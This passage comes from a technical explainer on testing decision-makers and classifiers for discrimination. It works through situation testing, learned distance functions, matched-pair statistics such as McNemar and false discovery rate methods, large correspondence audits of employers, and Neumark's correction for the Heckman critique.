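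Dwork and colleagues mention that some American college admissions offices add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. If an office adds 50 points, a disadvantaged student with 1,150 is comparable to another student with 1,200. A naive tester would instead match two students who both have 1,200. Which match is right depends on whether the same score is equally good evidence of ability for students who had different opportunities, and the scores alone don't show that. They think that machine learning can help to measure distances between members of the same group, but that comparisons across groups, which situation testing always requires, may need human insight.

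Even with an ideal distance, equal treatment is not enough to make a decision fair. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, imagines an admissions system that recommends rejecting every applicant. It treats similar people similarly, but applicants who could have succeeded at college still have good reason to complain. The nearest-neighbour method would give every applicant a score of zero, which is correct as a measure of discrimination but doesn't measure whether the system made good decisions.

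### Learning the weights from the decisions

In Lenders's table, applicants 3 and 4 are equally far from applicant 1 if race and postcode are ignored. Applicant 3 differs in credit history and applicant 4 in loan amount, and each difference adds 1 to the distance. But applicant 4 is the better comparator. The bank can explain its approval of applicant 3, who had never defaulted, more easily than its approval of applicant 4, who had defaulted like applicant 1 and only asked for a smaller loan. A useful distance would therefore give credit history more weight than loan amount.

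One way to find weights is to ask people. Lenders describes two proposals, one in which people rate how likely 200 individuals should be to receive a favourable decision and another in which they judge how similar pairs are. Both take time, and raters can be inconsistent or biased. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues instead derived weights from a causal graph.

Lenders and Calders (2021), in *Learning a Fair Distance Function for Situation Testing*, learn the weights from the decisions themselves. Their distance between two people is

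d(x, y) = √(Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²),

where *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are the two people's values for attribute *i*, and *wᵢ* is its weight. An optimisation program chooses weights that bring people with the same decision close together and push people with different decisions apart. It does this separately among men and among women, and a penalty discourages large weights. Credit history would receive a high weight at a bank that mostly refuses people who have defaulted, because refused and approved applicants differ on it much more than two approved applicants do.

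Separating the groups is meant to keep out attributes that merely stand in for the protected one. Suppose an employer favours men but ignores height. Tall applicants still do better on average, because men tend to be taller. Within each group, however, height doesn't help separate favourable decisions from unfavourable ones, so the penalty pushes its weight to zero. Lenders proves that this happens in the optimal solution for any attribute related to the decision only through the protected attribute.

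Lenders tested the idea on simulated employees whose wages depended on skill and working hours. The data also included one, four or seven attributes that, like height, depended only on sex. A biased decision-maker then changed some women's wages from high to low. The learned distance detected these cases better than equal weights did, especially when there were several irrelevant attributes. One would expect this, because with equal weights, a search for men who resemble a woman tends to return short men, even if their skills differ from hers.

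The results are harder to judge on real people. In the US census data, Lenders looked at the neighbours of a divorced 42-year-old with a capital gain (profit from selling assets) of $5,455. Ten neighbours chosen with equal weights had an average gain of $1,956, and all were divorced. Ten chosen with learned weights had an average gain of $5,092, but only three were divorced. The learned weights favour capital gains because they predict income better than divorce does. Nobody knows which people in the census faced discrimination, so there is no way to check which set of neighbours gives the right answer.

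A more basic problem with learning from decisions is that the decisions may be biased. Consider again the bank that refuses everyone in one postcode. The postcode separates refusals from approvals among its Black applicants and among its white applicants. Lenders's proof does not apply, because the postcode is related to the decision within each group. The program gives the postcode a high weight and matches the complainant with white people the bank refused in the same postcode, so the test misses the discrimination. The learned weights reflect whatever the bank acted on, whether lawful or not. Someone still has to rule out the postcode beforehand, and Lenders does assume that the analyst starts with a list of lawful attributes.

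Other learned distances can incorporate the protected attribute more directly. Famiani, Peiretti and Pensa (2024), in *Interpretable Fair Distance Learning for Categorical Data*, examine one that treats two values of an attribute as similar if they occur alongside the same values of other attributes. In their made-up dataset of 16 job applicants, a man and a woman with the same experience both want to work full-time as cybersecurity analysts. The employer hires him and rejects her. Yet the learned distance puts the man closer to a male data scientist, whom the employer also hires, than to the woman, who matches him in everything but gender.

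Searching men and women separately, as Luong and colleagues do, stops gender itself from affecting the ranking. Part-time work, which is more common among the women in this file, still affects the ranking through the measured distance between two jobs. Famiani and colleagues correct for this by favoring attributes that are only weakly related to gender, and a setting between 0 and 1 controls how strongly. At 1, an attribute's relevance to the comparison no longer matters, so the method could discard a lawful attribute such as experience merely because men and women differ on it.

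### How close is close enough

A search for the ten nearest men returns ten men even if none of them resembles the complainant. A small *k* keeps the neighbours similar but makes the score erratic, since with *k* = 4 a single decision changes it by 0.25. A larger *k* makes the score more stable but includes people who are less alike. Lenders tries values of 10, 20, 30 and 40 and keeps the one that best predicts decisions about unprotected people from decisions about their neighbours.

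Iritie and Lenders use everyone within a maximum distance instead of a fixed number of matches. To set the maximum, they find the distance from each person in the file to their nearest neighbour. The maximum is the third quartile of these distances plus 1.5 times the gap between the first and third quartiles. If the quartiles are 0.10 and 0.20, the maximum is 0.20 + 1.5 × 0.10 = 0.35, so the man at a distance of 0.43 in the loan example no longer counts as a match.

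A limit on distance also solves a problem with duplicates. If 15 men have identical records and *k* is 10, the program has to choose ten of them arbitrarily, and the score depends on the choice if the bank did not treat all 15 alike. With a limit, all 15 count. But the limit is derived from the file, so it will be large if most people in the file have no close neighbour. It excludes matches that are unusually poor for that file, and the rest may still be too poor to convince a court.

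Pappadà and Pauli tried a stricter kind of match. They put numerical attributes into bands and matched only people who shared every band and every category. They compared this with the nearest-neighbour score, using *k* = 32, on three datasets in which being non-white was the protected attribute:

| Dataset | Records | Favourable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US census | 45,222 | Income above $50,000 |
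| Parole in New York State | 40,704 | Lowest level of supervision |
| Custody in New York City | 7,458 | Minimum custody level |

They built versions of the data without discrimination, and others with discrimination added by changing the outcomes of, for example, 5 or 10 per cent of people. In the census data, only the banded score clearly distinguished the original data from the versions without discrimination. The nearest-neighbour score varied much less. They suggest that the nearest-neighbour score is less sensitive because it averages over 32 people, whereas a band may contain very few. The parole data led them to similar conclusions.

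However, the banded score is sometimes too sensitive, because it compares a person's outcome with the success rate of matched white people and leaves out matched non-white people. If 80 per cent of both groups succeed, every non-white person who does not still scores −0.8, where −1 is the worst possible. The same problem arises with Lenders's employer, who makes offers to 80 per cent of each sex. The census data is also an awkward test, because a person's income is not a decision that anyone made about them.

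### A difference at the cut-off

Loose matching can produce a difference even when the classifier ignores the protected attribute. Suppose a bank approves everyone with an income of at least $50,000 and uses nothing else. It refuses a woman who earns $49,000. The file contains these neighbours:

| | Incomes of the four nearest | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Women | $46,000, $47,000, $48,000, $50,000 | 3 of 4 |
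| Men | $48,000, $50,000, $51,000, $52,000 | 1 of 4 |

The score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which is higher than in the earlier example where the method flagged the complainant. But the bank applied one rule to everybody and would have refused a man with $49,000 as well. The matches look good because everyone's income is within $3,000 of hers, and the men are on average exactly as close to her as the women are. However, most of the men earn more than she does, and most of the women earn less. This tends to happen wherever men in the file earn more than women, because there are then more men just above any given income and more women just below it.

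Far from the cut-off, the same mismatch doesn't affect the score. The bank refused the neighbours of both sexes of a woman who earns $30,000, so her score is zero. A tester who finds many flagged cases should therefore check whether they cluster near a cut-off, and whether the differences shrink when the maximum distance is reduced. If the tester can run the classifier, a flip test on the complainant's record will give the same decision for both sexes. In Alvarez and Ruggieri's synthetic loan experiment, the classifier also receives only salary and account balance, so any difference between matched men and women must come from those two figures.

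A fixed cut-off is hard to reconcile with individual fairness. If the cut-off is an income of $50,000, someone with $49,999 has no chance of a loan and someone with $50,000 is certain of one, although the distance between them is tiny. Dwork and colleagues avoid such jumps by letting the classifier decide partly at random, so that the chance of approval can rise gradually with income, but few banks would want to explain random loan decisions to their customers.

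### When nobody is comparable

Some complainants have no comparator in the file. This happens more often as the tester includes more attributes, because fewer people match on all of them. It also happens when the groups differ on an attribute that matters for the decision. In one version of Lenders's simulation, men's working hours averaged 8 on an arbitrary scale and women's averaged 5. The men nearest to a woman who works short hours are then likely to work longer than she does, and they have higher wages partly for that reason. A search for a fixed number of neighbours will count the whole wage difference as discrimination. Lenders recommends that a human auditor decide whether the neighbours are similar enough to support a judgement.

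Iritie and Lenders give no score to a person with nobody from the other group within the maximum distance. To score everyone, Pappadà and Pauli add the attributes one at a time and, if a person has no match on all of them, use the last set that gave a match. They repeat this with the attributes in different orders and average the results. In the worst case, they compare the person with the whole unprotected group, so the score measures a gap between groups instead of a difference in how similar people were treated. It seems better to leave the score out, or at least to report how many attributes were used to match.

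Even when every complainant has matches, those matches may come from too few people. In the New York City custody data, 88.29 per cent of the 7,458 people are non-white, which leaves about 870 white people. If the method compared every non-white person with 32 white neighbours, each white person would appear in about 240 comparisons on average. One mistaken record could then affect hundreds of scores, and many flagged cases may depend on how a few white people were treated.

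A decision can be unfair even when it has no score. If a company employs only women as cleaners and underpays them because they are women, the search will find no man in a similar job to compare them with. Iritie and Lenders point out that auditors can still rely on evidence that is not statistical.

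## Repeating the test and averaging the results

One discordant pair from a human decision-maker may be due to luck, such as a vacancy filled between two visits. The National Research Council's *Experimental Methods for Assessing Discrimination* (2004) notes that two testers who visit the same rental office may also deal with different agents. If researchers send more pairs, such accidents should favour each group about equally often, and a consistent preference for one group will stand out. But researchers typically audit each firm only once, so most such studies are weak evidence about any single firm.

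A tester can repeat the test in several ways, and the average describes something different in each case:

| What the tester repeats | What the average describes |
|---|---|
| Applications to one employer | How that employer tends to treat the two groups |
| Pairs made from many base profiles | How one classifier treats profiles of that kind |
| Pairs that use many different names | How the decision-maker responds to names typical of each group |
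| The same pair, sent again to a model whose output varies | How likely each decision is for that one pair |
| Matched records of similar people | How people like the complainant fared in each group |

Sending the same pair again is useful only if the output can change. A deterministic classifier always returns the same output for the same input, so repeating the test adds no information. Suppose a tester submits one discordant pair ten times and records it as ten pairs. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if neither group had an advantage, will be 0.002, although the evidence is still a single pair. That pair is enough to show that the changed entry affected this decision, but how the classifier treats untested profiles remains uncertain.

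If a tester runs ten profiles 20 times each through a model whose output varies between runs, the results are not 200 independent pairs, because runs of the same profile tend to agree. The National Research Council makes a similar point about Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, where the errors for the four résumés sent to one advertisement are correlated and the analysis has to allow for this.

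The test also needs repeating with different names. A tester who runs 10,000 profiles under the names Emily and Lakisha will measure very precisely how a classifier responds to those two names. Testing more names might reveal that the classifier reacts oddly to one of them, which running more profiles will not.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

Suppose a tester submits 200 pairs, each with a man's and a woman's version of one application. In 12 pairs the classifier approves only the man, and in 4 it approves only the woman. In the other 184 it gives both versions the same decision. The share of pairs in which the woman does worse, 6 per cent here, is the gross adverse treatment. Subtracting the 2 per cent in which the man does worse gives the net adverse treatment, 4 percentage points.

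The exact sign test, also known as the exact McNemar test, uses only the 16 discordant pairs. If neither sex had an advantage, each of these pairs would be as likely to favour the man as the woman, like the toss of a coin. The probability of at least 12 heads in 16 tosses is

2,517 / 65,536 = 0.038.

A result of 12 to 4 in the women's favour would have been just as striking, so the two-sided p-value is twice this, or about 0.077. At the usual 0.05 threshold, the tester cannot rule out chance. With a deterministic classifier, chance means the luck of which profiles the tester drew. If 400 pairs split 24 to 8, the net difference is still 4 points, but the p-value falls to about 0.007.

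The exact test is more cautious than it needs to be. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013) compares several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference and between 10 and 100 pairs. A test at the 5 per cent level may raise a false alarm up to 5 per cent of the time, but the exact test's rate was barely above 3 per cent even with 100 pairs. The paper advises against the exact test and recommends the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. The mid-p test's false alarm rate did not exceed 5 per cent in any scenario.

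For the split of 12 to 4, the mid-p value is 0.049, so the result is significant by one test but not the other. The tester should choose the test before seeing the data. A confidence interval is more informative here than either p-value. A rough 95 per cent interval for the net difference runs from 0.1 to 7.9 points, so the advantage for men could be negligible or nearly twice as large as the tester measured.

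A test report should also give the total number of pairs. A split of 12 to 4 gives the same p-value whether it comes from 200 pairs or 20,000, but with 20,000 pairs the net difference would be only 0.04 percentage points.

### Neighbours as substitutes for repetitions

Someone who has only a file of past decisions cannot resubmit a woman's application. Alvarez and Ruggieri compare the problem to testing whether a coin is fair, which takes many tosses. Situation testing uses matched records in place of repeated submissions.

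They also put a confidence interval around the difference in refusal rates between the *k* nearest women and the *k* nearest men. If *p*₁ is the women's rate, *p*₀ the men's and Δ the difference, the lower end of the interval is

Δ − z √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀))/k),

where *z* is 1.645 for a one-sided 95 per cent interval. Suppose the bank refused 12 of 15 women and 6 of 15 men. The rates are 0.8 and 0.4, the difference is 0.40, and the lower bound is

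0.40 − 1.645 √((0.16 + 0.24)/15) = 0.13.

The bound is above zero, so the difference counts as statistically significant.

The formula is unreliable when refusal rates are extreme. If the bank refused all 15 women and none of the men, both products under the square root are zero and the interval has no width. Alvarez and Ruggieri report a case like this, with refusal rates of 1.00 and 0.00 and a two-sided interval from 1.00 to 1.00. So few people can't justify that certainty, because a bank that refused such women only 82 per cent of the time would still refuse 15 in a row about once in 20 tries. For small samples, Alvarez and Ruggieri refer readers to other methods, which the statistician Newcombe compared in 1998. One of these gives a lower bound of about 0.78 for 15 refusals against none. The formula also fails when the bank refused everyone in both groups, because the interval then runs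 from zero to zero, which looks like proof of equal treatment.

A better formula would not solve the larger problem, which is that neighbours are different people with different incomes and debts, not independent repetitions of one person's application. If the bank follows a fixed rule, each neighbour's outcome was certain from the start, and the split among them depends on how many meet the rule.

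The bank with the $50,000 cut-off in the previous section refused three of the four nearest women but only one of the four nearest men, because the men earned slightly more. With only four neighbours in each group, the lower bound is just below zero. If a larger file showed the same proportions among 40 women and 40 men, the bound would rise to 0.34, and the tester would report a significant difference even though the bank ignores sex. Adding neighbours reduces random error, but it does not correct a mismatch between the groups.

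The number of neighbours also affects how many cases the test finds. Alvarez and Ruggieri tested all 1,712 women in a synthetic file of 5,000 loan applicants. Ordinary situation testing found 44 significant cases with 15 neighbours in each group, and 148 with 250, for the same women and classifier. A group of 250 women includes about one in seven of the women in the file, so it is hard to call them all similar to the woman being tested.

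Alvarez and Ruggieri use neighbours even when the tester could run the classifier again, because they want to know whether a woman's case belongs to a pattern or is an exception. Rerunning her record cannot show that. A court may well want to know it too, but the pattern concerns the people around her, and she may have been treated differently from them.

### When opposite preferences cancel out

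An average difference can be zero even when the decision-maker discriminates in every case. Suppose an employer's program gives men five extra points when they apply for warehouse jobs and women five extra points when they apply for care jobs. A tester runs 100 pairs for each kind of job. Sex affects every score, but the average difference in score between the men's and women's versions is zero, and if the discordant pairs split evenly, the sign test gives a p-value of 1.

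With a deterministic classifier, the remedy is to report the number of discordant pairs in each direction as well as the net difference, preferably for each kind of job. With human employers, discordant pairs in both directions may also be due to chance. If a researcher sends one pair to each of 100 employers who toss a coin between the man and the woman, about half will choose the man. The result will be about the same for 100 employers of whom half always choose the man and half always choose the woman. Sending each employer a second pair distinguishes the two groups, because the coin-tossers will repeat their first choice only about half the time, while the others always will.

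In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2020) suppose that each job has one probability of calling back a white applicant and another of calling back a Black applicant, and that the job discriminates if the two differ. They prove that two applications from each group are enough to estimate how much the gap varies between jobs once luck is removed. The proof assumes that an employer's response to one application does not depend on the others, which would be false if employers stopped calling once they had enough good applicants. Kline and Walters found no sign of this in an experiment in Mexico City that sent eight applications to each job, but they doubt that the assumption would hold for many more applications.

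A reanalysis of Bertrand and Mullainathan's data found that the callback gap between white and Black applicants had a standard deviation across jobs of 8.2 percentage points, more than twice the average gap. Most jobs barely discriminated and a few did so heavily. At least 13 per cent of jobs discriminated against Black applicants, but the data are consistent with no job discriminating against white ones, so the 3.5 per cent of advertisements that favoured African-American names could all be due to chance. In Mexico City, by contrast, at least 9 per cent of jobs discriminated against women and at least 19 per cent against men. The average gap hid the discrimination against women because women received more callbacks overall.

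### How discrimination varied among large employers

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, looked for such differences between companies. They sent about 83,600 fictitious applications to 108 large firms, aiming for 125 entry-level jobs at each firm, every one in a different county. Most jobs received eight applications in four pairs, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. Testing each firm in many places let them distinguish a company-wide pattern from the habits of one manager. They used about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex, and found no clear sign that employers treated names within a group differently.

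Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 per cent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 per cent of those with Black names. The gap averaged 2.1 percentage points but varied widely between firms, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points after the researchers allowed for chance. They estimate that the fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

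For sex, the average gap was close to zero, but the standard deviation between firms was 2.7 points, larger than for race. Some firms favoured men and others favoured women. Clothing stores tended to prefer women, while wholesalers of durable goods leaned slightly towards men. Reporting only the average would have suggested that sex hardly mattered to large employers. The gaps for race did not cancel out in this way, since the results are consistent with no firm favouring Black names.

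Many of these firms run their hiring websites on other companies' software. The racial gap varied little from one software provider to another, so Kline and colleagues think screening algorithms probably don't explain the differences between firms.

Even 1,000 applications give only an imprecise estimate of the gap at a single firm. With 500 applications under each set of names and a contact rate of 24 per cent, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.7 points if the applications were independent, which is larger than the average gap. Sending applications under both sets of names to the same jobs makes the estimate more precise.

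### Testing everyone at once

A tester who examines every person in a file will find some significant differences by chance. If the bank treated none of the 1,712 women differently because of sex, and the test's false positive rate were exactly the nominal 5 per cent, about 86 women would still have significant results. The number in any one file could be much higher or lower, because the same men appear in many women's comparisons, and an odd decision about one man affects every comparison that includes him. Alvarez and Ruggieri adjust the significance level when they test one person for several kinds of discrimination, but they use 5 per cent for each woman when they count significant cases.

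The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 1,712 women, each p-value would have to be below 0.00003. This makes even one false finding unlikely, but the tester will miss many real cases.

Another approach is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of findings that are false. The usual method, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit equal to its rank divided by the number of tests, multiplied by the acceptable rate. The tester finds the last p-value that is within its limit and accepts it together with all the smaller ones. With five tests and a rate of 5 per cent, the limits rise in steps of 0.01:

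| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 |

The method accepts the first four results, whereas Bonferroni's correction accepts only the first. Yashwant and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg method for the 90 separate evaluations in their audit of hiring software. Without correction, they could have expected four or five false alarms from 90 tests of an unbiased system.

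Kline and colleagues used a related method to identify 23 of the 108 firms as discriminating against Black applicants. At a false discovery rate of 5 per cent, they expect at least 22 of the 23 to be correct. These firms accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the contacts that Black applicants lost, so a regulator could find much of the discrimination by investigating relatively few firms.

The method takes into account how common discrimination is among all the firms, so the same result is stronger evidence against a firm if many others discriminate. In the extreme case Kline and Walters describe, where no employer discriminates, even the most suspicious pattern would be due to chance. The method is a sensible way for a regulator to decide whom to investigate, but it is harder to justify as proof against a particular company, which could fairly object that its competitors' behaviour is not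 evidence of its own.

Judging a single employer takes many applications, because a fair employer can appear to discriminate by chance. Suppose a researcher sends two white and two Black applicants to an employer who calls back half of all applicants at random. The employer will call both white applicants and neither Black one about once in 16 times. With five applicants from each group, it will call all the white applicants and none of the Black ones about once in 1,024 times. Kline and Walters estimate that in a 2015 experiment at least 85 per cent of the jobs that called both white applicants and neither Black one were discriminating. They calculate that with ten applications to each job, a regulator could detect only 7 to 10 per cent of discriminating jobs while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2 per cent of the others.

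### How large a difference to tolerate

A statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter, so testers often set a tolerance, the largest difference they will accept. Alvarez and Ruggieri use zero by default and expect this to be changed where the legal context requires it. They treat a case as significant only if the whole confidence interval lies above the tolerance. In the case with 12 refusals out of 15 for women and 6 out of 15 for men, the measured difference is 0.40 but the lower bound is 0.13, so the case is significant at a tolerance of 0.10 but not at 0.20.

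Yashwant and colleagues base some of their limits on the four-fifths rule, an American guideline that treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it is below 80 per cent of another group's. Like other comparisons of group rates, it can miss individual discrimination. Suppose that in the test with 200 pairs the classifier approved 100 of the men's versions. It then approved 92 of the women's, since 12 pairs favoured the man and 4 the woman. The ratio of 0.92 satisfies the rule, but the classifier rejected 12 women's applications that it would have approved as men's.

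The right tolerance depends on how the tester made the comparison. If changing only the sex entry changes a deterministic classifier's decision, noise can't be the cause, and it is hard to see why any such case should be tolerated. With matched records, some difference would appear even under fair treatment, so a tolerance above zero makes more sense.

Testers should also set the tolerance before seeing the results. Yashwant and colleagues report each measure under both a strict research threshold and a looser one for executives and lawyers. They label the looser threshold clearly, but a company that has both will be tempted to quote whichever one its software passes. They also ran a neutral baseline as a control, which shows how much a measure can move when nobody has added a sign of group membership. One of their borderline findings concerned this baseline.

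### When no difference appears

A tester who finds no significant difference should report how large a difference the test could have detected. Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016), in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies*, point out that this is difficult to work out in advance because it depends on how many pairs will agree. Suppose the true net difference is 4 percentage points. By a standard approximation, the number of pairs needed for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result is:

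| Pairs favouring men | Pairs favouring women | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2% | About 390 |
| 22% | 18% | About 1,960 |

The second test needs five times as many pairs because far more of its discordant pairs cancel out. Even in the first case, 200 pairs would have only about an even chance of detecting the difference. A small pilot can help the tester estimate how often pairs will disagree before choosing how many to run.

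Complete agreement also leaves some doubt. If 1.5 per cent of profiles would produce a discordant pair, a random sample of 200 would contain none about once in 20 times. A null result for one firm can mean little. At a false discovery rate of 5 per cent, Kline and colleagues could not identify a single company that discriminated against women, although the spread of results between companies indicates that some did. They add that a firm might use equal callback rates to answer a charge of discrimination, but would probably need further evidence, because bias can appear later in the hiring process or affect applicants with other qualifications.

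These calculations assume that the test works. If the software removes names before scoring, or a programming error submits the same version twice, every pair will agree no matter how many the tester runs. The tester can check for such faults by planting a difference of known size and seeing whether the test detects it, as a 2026 audit did (see the section on language models). For example, the tester could run the same pairs through a copy of the classifier that deducts five points from every woman's score, then try smaller deductions until the test misses them.

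A planted difference can also reveal a poor choice of base profiles. If every base profile has a degree and at least ten years of experience, the employer's program from earlier sections invites both versions of each profile to an interview. The five-point bonus for men then never changes a decision, no matter how many pairs are tested.

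## Unequal spread in what the decision-maker cannot see

In 1993 Heckman and Siegelman showed that a badly chosen base profile can create or reverse a difference, as well as hide one, even when an employer holds everyone to the same standard. They assumed that the two applications match in everything they show, and that the two groups have the same average in everything the applications leave out. The problem arises if those unseen qualities vary more widely in one group than in the other.

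They were reviewing audits in which pairs of Black and white testers applied for jobs. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, returned to the results from three cities:

| City | Audits | Both got the job | Neither did | Only the white tester | Only the Black tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 197 | 22 | 147 | 19 | 9 |
| Washington | 241 | 40 | 141 | 46 | 14 |
| Denver | 145 | 23 | 103 | 7 | 12 |

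In Chicago and Denver, the two testers fared alike about 86 per cent of the time. But in most of the audits that count as equal treatment, neither tester got the job, and an employer who turns both away reveals little about how he would choose between them. Heckman was therefore generous to the employers when he wrote that only "a zealot" could see pervasive discrimination in such data. In Washington, only one tester got the job in 60 audits, and it was the white tester in 46 of them, which is very unlikely to be luck. Heckman's other argument, that the gaps may result from the level of applicant quality at which the researchers matched the testers, is harder to answer.

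### One threshold and two spreads

Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, sets out the argument as a model of an employer with a threshold. In a simplified version, each applicant has a visible quality *x*, which the researcher sets at the same level for both members of a pair, and an unseen quality *u*, which the researcher does not control. The applicant succeeds if

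x + u > c,

where *c* is the threshold. The unseen quality follows a bell curve with an average of zero in both groups and a standard deviation of σ, which may differ between them. An applicant needs an unseen quality above *c* − *x*, so the chance of success is

Φ((x − c)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

Let the threshold be 1 for everybody, and let σ be 1 in one group (the wider group) and 0.8 in the other (the narrower group). The success rates are then:

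| Visible quality | Wider group | Narrower group | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 10.6% | Wider group favoured |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | Equal treatment |
| 2 | 84.1% | 89.4% | Narrower group favoured |

An applicant with a visible quality of 0 needs an unusually high unseen quality to succeed, which is more common in the wider group. An applicant with a visible quality of 2 fails only if the unseen quality is unusually low, which is also more common in the wider group. A researcher who writes weak résumés will therefore report discrimination against the narrower group, while one who writes strong résumés will report that the same employer discriminates against the wider group. Sending more applications will reduce the random error in these results but not the bias.

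The same mechanism can conceal real discrimination. Suppose the employer deducts 0.25 from the quality of everyone in the wider group. At a visible quality of 0, the group's success rate falls to 10.6 per cent, the same as the narrower group's, so the test detects no discrimination. At a visible quality of 2, it falls to 77.3 per cent, which is 12.1 points below the narrower group's rate. The deduction accounts for only 6.8 of those points.

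Neumark simulated studies with no discrimination and 2,000 applicants from each group. The standard deviation of what the decision-maker could not see was 1.5 in one group and 1 in the other. The usual analysis produced false effects of about ten percentage points, favoring one group or the other depending on the quality of the applications.

It is uncertain whether real groups differ in this way. Some economists have thought it plausible that unseen quality varies more among Black workers than among white workers, but Neumark reports that an earlier study of his found no sign that employers know less about Black workers. The argument is stronger for age. Neumark, Burn and Button (2016), in *Experimental Age Discrimination Evidence and the Heckman Critique*, point out that differences in people's investments in their skills add up over a career, so older applicants may vary more than younger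 ones in ways a résumé does not show.

Neumark also doubts that researchers, who do not see the real applicants, can tell whether their résumés count as weak or strong. Under the model, though, if fewer than half of the applicants succeed in a group that faces no penalty, their visible quality must be below the threshold. Most hiring studies get callback rates well below half, so if the model is right, unequal spread will usually favour the group whose unseen qualities vary more.

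The National Research Council cites a 2002 reply by Murphy, who argued that audits give an unbiased estimate if the pairs match on every qualification whose distribution varies by race. That is true in the model, but a researcher cannot match applicants on qualities that the applications leave out.

### Neumark's correction

Neumark found a way to estimate the difference in spread from the test's own results. The more the unseen part varies, the less a change in the visible part affects the success rate. In the example without a deduction, raising the visible quality from 0 to 2 adds 78.9 percentage points to the narrower group's success rate but only 68.3 to the wider group's. If researchers send applications of varying quality, they can compare how strongly each group's success rate responds to quality. Most studies do not allow this, because their designers tried to make all the applicants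 equally good.

The case with the hidden deduction shows how the correction works. Each success rate corresponds to a value of *z* on the standard bell curve:

| Visible quality | Narrower group's rate | *z* | Wider group's rate | *z* | Wider group's *z* × 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.6% | −1.25 | 10.6% | −1.25 | −1.56 |
| 2 | 89.4% | 1.25 | 77.3% | 0.75 | 0.94 |

Between the two levels of quality, *z* rises by 2.5 in the narrower group and by 2.0 in the wider group, so the wider group's spread must be 2.5/2.0 = 1.25 times the narrower group's. Multiplying the wider group's values by 1.25 puts both groups on the same scale. Its values are then 0.31 lower at both levels, which is the deduction of 0.25 divided by the narrower group's standard deviation of 0.8. With real data, researchers estimate the penalty and the relative spread together, using a heteroskedastic probit model.

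Besides the bell curve and the threshold, the calculation assumes that a given qualification adds the same amount to an employer's estimate of an applicant in either group. Researchers who varied several qualifications can partly check this assumption, because if only the spread differs, the effect of every qualification should be smaller by the same proportion in the group with the wider spread.

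Bertrand and Mullainathan sent both stronger and weaker résumés, so their data suit the method. The usual analysis gives a callback gap of 3.0 percentage points. Neumark estimates that the unseen qualities of Black applicants had a standard deviation 15 to 37 per cent larger than those of white applicants, depending on the sample and the control variables. Removing that difference increases the gap to between 5.4 and 8.6 points. The wider spread apparently helped Black applicants, whose résumés were mostly below the threshold, and so hid part of the discrimination.

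These estimates are much less certain than the original one. The standard error rises from less than 1 point to about 4, so the lowest corrected gap, 5.4 points among women, could be due to chance. None of the estimated differences in spread is statistically significant either.

The method relies on the pattern that stronger résumés helped applicants with white names more than those with African-American names. This could be because unseen quality varies more among Black applicants, but it could also be because employers gave them less credit for the same qualifications. That would itself be a form of discrimination, and it would break the method's main assumption. The check on several qualifications would not detect it if employers discounted all of them equally. Neumark thinks this unlikely when there are many qualifications, but an employer who skims a résumé after noticing the name might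 discount them all by roughly the same amount.

In his simulations, breaking the assumption exaggerated real discrimination but did not create evidence of discrimination where there was none. He adds that the consequences are less clear when the threshold differs from the average unseen quality, as it presumably does in most hiring.

### Ten studies re-examined

Researchers in 23 countries have run more than 80 experiments on discrimination in jobs and housing since 2000, and nearly all of them found it. Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, identified ten with the data that the correction needs. Six concerned jobs and four concerned rented homes. Some of their results, in percentage points, were:

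| Test | Usual gap | Corrected gap | Minority's spread relative to majority's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in Belgium, Turkish applicants | −8.2 | +4.4 (not significant) | 0.49 |
| Jobs in Sweden, Middle Eastern applicants | −9.5 | −10.2 | 1.03 |
| Jobs in Malaysia, Malay against Chinese applicants | −15.2 | +24.4 | 0.11 |
| Jobs in Canada, Chinese applicants | −5.3 | −13.1 | 1.46 |
| Jobs in Canada, Pakistani applicants | −7.3 | −7.6 (not significant) | 0.97 |
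| Homes in the United States, Black applicants | −9.0 | −9.2 | 1.08 |

The six job studies gave 13 estimates. All 13 showed significant discrimination before the correction, but only six still did afterwards. Neumark and Rich conclude that the evidence of discrimination in hiring is less robust than it seems.

The count makes the change look more uniform than it was. Of the seven estimates that no longer show discrimination, four changed sign, and of those only the Malaysian one is significantly different from zero. The three that kept their sign still point to discrimination but are too imprecise to establish it. The estimate for Pakistani applicants in Canada hardly moved, but its standard error rose from 0.9 points to 7.8, so the result does not suggest that employers treated them fairly. The Malaysian reversal depends on the unseen qualities of Chinese applicants varying about nine times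 as much as those of Malay applicants, which is hard to believe.

All seven estimates from the housing studies remained significant. Neumark and Rich suggest that landlords care mainly about whether a tenant can pay, which an application can show fairly well, while an employer has to work with the person and may worry about many things that a résumé omits. The threshold model may also help explain this, because about half of the majority applicants in several of the housing tests got a positive reply, and at that level spread makes little difference. One Swedish study fits this explanation. Landlords replied positively to 51 per cent of majority applicants, and the correction changed the gap in replies only from 17.1 points to 18.2. They offered an immediate viewing to 25 per cent, and the correction increased that gap from 9.1 points to 14.6.

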